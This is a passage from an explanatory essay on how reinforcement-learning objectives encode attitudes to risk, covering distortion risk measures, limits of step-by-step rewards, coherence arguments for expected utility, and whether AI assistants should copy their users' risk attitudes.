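
J = ∫₀^∞ r(P(G > z)) dz.

This is the rank-dependent formula in continuous form, and researchers call J a distortion risk measure. A common example is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. If that fraction is one tenth, r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. With the example agent's utilities as rewards, L1 scores 1, L2 scores 0.9, and L3 and L4 both score 0. A system trained this way chooses L1 over L2 but is indifferent between L3 and L4, because the score depends only on the worst tenth of cases.

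Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to train on a wider class of objectives that also allows reference points and loss aversion. Ordinary methods credit the actions in an attempt in proportion to its total reward. Their method first multiplies each small step of reward by the slope of r at the probability of exceeding that step. For r(p) = p², the slope is 2p. If a system's current behaviour produces L2, an attempt that ends with $1 million gets a credit of 1.98 and one that ends with $5 million gets 2.18, where ordinary training would give 1 and 2. Training therefore mainly pushes the system to avoid the 1% chance of nothing.

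They also prove that the best behaviour under such an objective may have to be random, whereas an expected utility maximiser never gains by tossing a coin between its options. With the optimistic function r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² and the same rewards, a sure reward of 1 and a 29.3% chance of a reward of 2 are both worth 1, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 1.15.

Some training methods for language models use this optimistic function under another name. Users often sample several answers to a hard problem and look for one that works. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) discusses training a model directly on the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which for K = 2 is the function just described. With eight answers, raising p from 10% to 11% adds 3.7 percentage points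 to the objective, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds almost nothing. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) covers graded rewards, where the model is scored on the best of its K answers.

This objective is reasonable if the user takes K answers, because it is then the ordinary probability of success for the batch. It is risk-seeking only if the user takes one answer.

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) also favours high rewards, with an adjustable objective that lies between the average and the maximum. But it applies an exponential utility function to rewards and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its ranking of reward distributions satisfies independence. *RiskPO* (2025) shapes the whole distribution of rewards instead of its average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces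 a single fixed risk attitude with a model that developers can condition on different ones. Earlier researchers had tried this idea in standard reinforcement learning by varying the parameters of the risk measure during training. These methods target rewards for a model's own outputs, and a separate experiment would be needed to find out whether a model trained to take risks on proofs also gives bolder advice about money.

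### What step-by-step rewards can't express

In general, a developer can't make an agent risk-averse just by adjusting the rewards and leaving the training method alone. Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward at each step that depends only on the current situation and action. The agent's return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same way, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. A second reward function therefore can't produce a return that is a curved version of the first one's, such as its logarithm, and this rules out all the standard risk-averse utility functions.

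For example, suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total undiscounted reward, and it can choose between 1 more for certain and an even chance of 3 more or nothing. With a total of 0 so far, it takes the certain 1, which has an expected utility of 1, against 0.87 for the gamble. With a total of 8, it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 3.07, against 3 for the certain 1. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in what the agent has already collected.

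There is an exception when every situation can arise in only one way, as in a branching tree. The situation then reveals the history, so a developer can place a suitable reward at the end of each branch. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and that the rewards would encourage different behaviour in other environments. The theorem also concerns how a reward function ranks *all* ways of behaving, whereas any single fixed way of behaving can be the best one under some reward function. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best behaviour, so it matters how the reward function ranks imperfect ones.

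Their theorem is about curved utility, which is still a form of expected utility. Probability weighting is harder to train for because it generally violates independence. The average of any reward, even one that depends on the entire history, is linear in the probabilities of the histories, so the resulting preferences satisfy independence. An agent with the square-root utility needs only a record of its running total and a reward at the end. Lepel and Barakat prove that an agent with a weighted objective needs to know only its situation, its running total and the time, but the developer also has to change what training maximises.

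Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms for learning rewards from people try to fit a step-by-step reward function. No such function can represent the preferences of someone who weights probabilities, so the algorithm will return the closest fit and treat whatever it can't explain as error.

### Pressure towards expected utility

Some writers expect the problem to disappear as systems improve. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that an agent that never follows a strategy that is worse by its own standards must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Its opening example is a money pump for someone with circular preferences over pizza toppings. The essay grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a machine much more capable than we are will look coherent to us because we won't notice its remaining mistakes.

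The argument is strong against circular preferences, which can cost an agent a penny over and over. It is weaker against probability weighting, because the example agent loses less than 0.0099 in the first money pump, and nothing if it is resolute. Ordinary training on average reward would penalize the agent more. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, choosing L1 over L2 lowers the average reward by 0.09, about nine times the loss in the money pump. But that penalty comes from the developer's choice to reward the average. Training on the worst tenth of cases would instead penalize choosing L2.

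Training also does the least to correct probability weighting in the gambles where the weighting matters most. Weighting hardly affects how a resolute agent handles many small independent gambles, so training has little to correct there. Its effect appears in large, rare gambles, which a system may hardly ever encounter in training.

The forum essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) suggests that expected utility may be one of several patterns that a mind can settle into. Its example, borrowed from Scott Garrabrant, is an economy that faces a possible flood. People who fear floods spend money preparing for one, so they have less influence over what the economy produces if no flood comes. The possibility of a flood has therefore changed what the economy "prefers" when there is no flood. This violates independence, yet economies grow more powerful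 over time. The essay calls this only a possible example because its author knows of no theory of how an economy protects itself from invaders or thieves, but adds that there is no such theory for expected utility maximisers either.

A commenter replied that agents which care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest, if competing means having more effect on the distant future. The author answered that such agents might find it useful to create others with different concerns. Neither point bears directly on probability weighting, since an agent can care only about the distant future and still weight probabilities. The essay also suggests that people sometimes imitate a theory of rational choice after hearing that they should, which may matter more for language models. A model trained on their writing might do the same, and could come to obey independence because its training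 data include advice to do so, without ever losing anything by violating it.

### Whose attitude to risk

When a system acts for someone else, its developers have to decide how it should treat risk rather than accept whatever training produces by default. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, illustrates the problem with two diners. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant doesn't take reservations, and each estimates a 50% chance of getting in. Nate goes there anyway, while Kate books the mediocre place. An assistant that knew only their values and probabilities would send both to the fashionable restaurant. If Kate had the example agent's r, she would try the fashionable restaurant only if she valued dinner there more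 than four times as much as dinner at the mediocre one.

One could say that Kate simply values reliability, which amounts to redescribing the outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention this approach but don't favour it. They concentrate on people who care more about avoiding the worst results, and show how much expected utility leaves out by comparing three bets, with payoffs in utility:

| Bet | Expected utility | Value to an agent with r(p) = p² |
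|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning 10 or losing 1 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| Even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001 | 4.5 | About −500,000 |
| One-in-a-million chance of winning 5,500,000, otherwise losing 1 | 4.5 | About −1 |

An assistant that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between the three. Few of its users would be.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of an agent's relationship to its user. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to produce good outcomes, and its developers should set its attitude to risk or keep it within narrow limits. Human professions differ in a similar way. Personal assistants mostly settle with their clients how to act for them, while professional rules constrain how lawyers act for theirs.

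The proxy model fits Kate's dinner well because she bears the whole risk, but it fits less well when other people share the losses. A reckless user's proxy would also be reckless with those people's interests, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that this can expose developers to legal, moral and reputational liability. They also discuss whether developers should make caution the default. Maximin would be too cautious for nearly any purpose, and even r(p) = p² would make an assistant refuse many small gambles that, by the end of the year, its user would be glad to have taken.

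The tool model is harder to apply when a system makes decisions for many users. A developer whose system makes a million small, independent decisions can expect the results to average out, which is a reason to make it nearly risk-neutral. But each user is affected by only a few of those results. The decisions may not be independent either, since copies of one model can all make the same bet at the same time. Buchanan and Foster note that when many delegated choices meet in one market, a model's attitude to risk is no longer just a private matter, because it affects how resources are allocated.

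A proxy also has to know which attitude to copy. If Kate thinks of her caution as prudence, her assistant should measure her r and use it. If she thinks of it as nerves, she may want an assistant that overrules it, as Savage overruled his own first choice. Her bookings look the same either way, so the assistant would have to ask her. Her answer may not be a reliable guide, because Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's choices in hypothetical gambles don't predict what they do in real ones.
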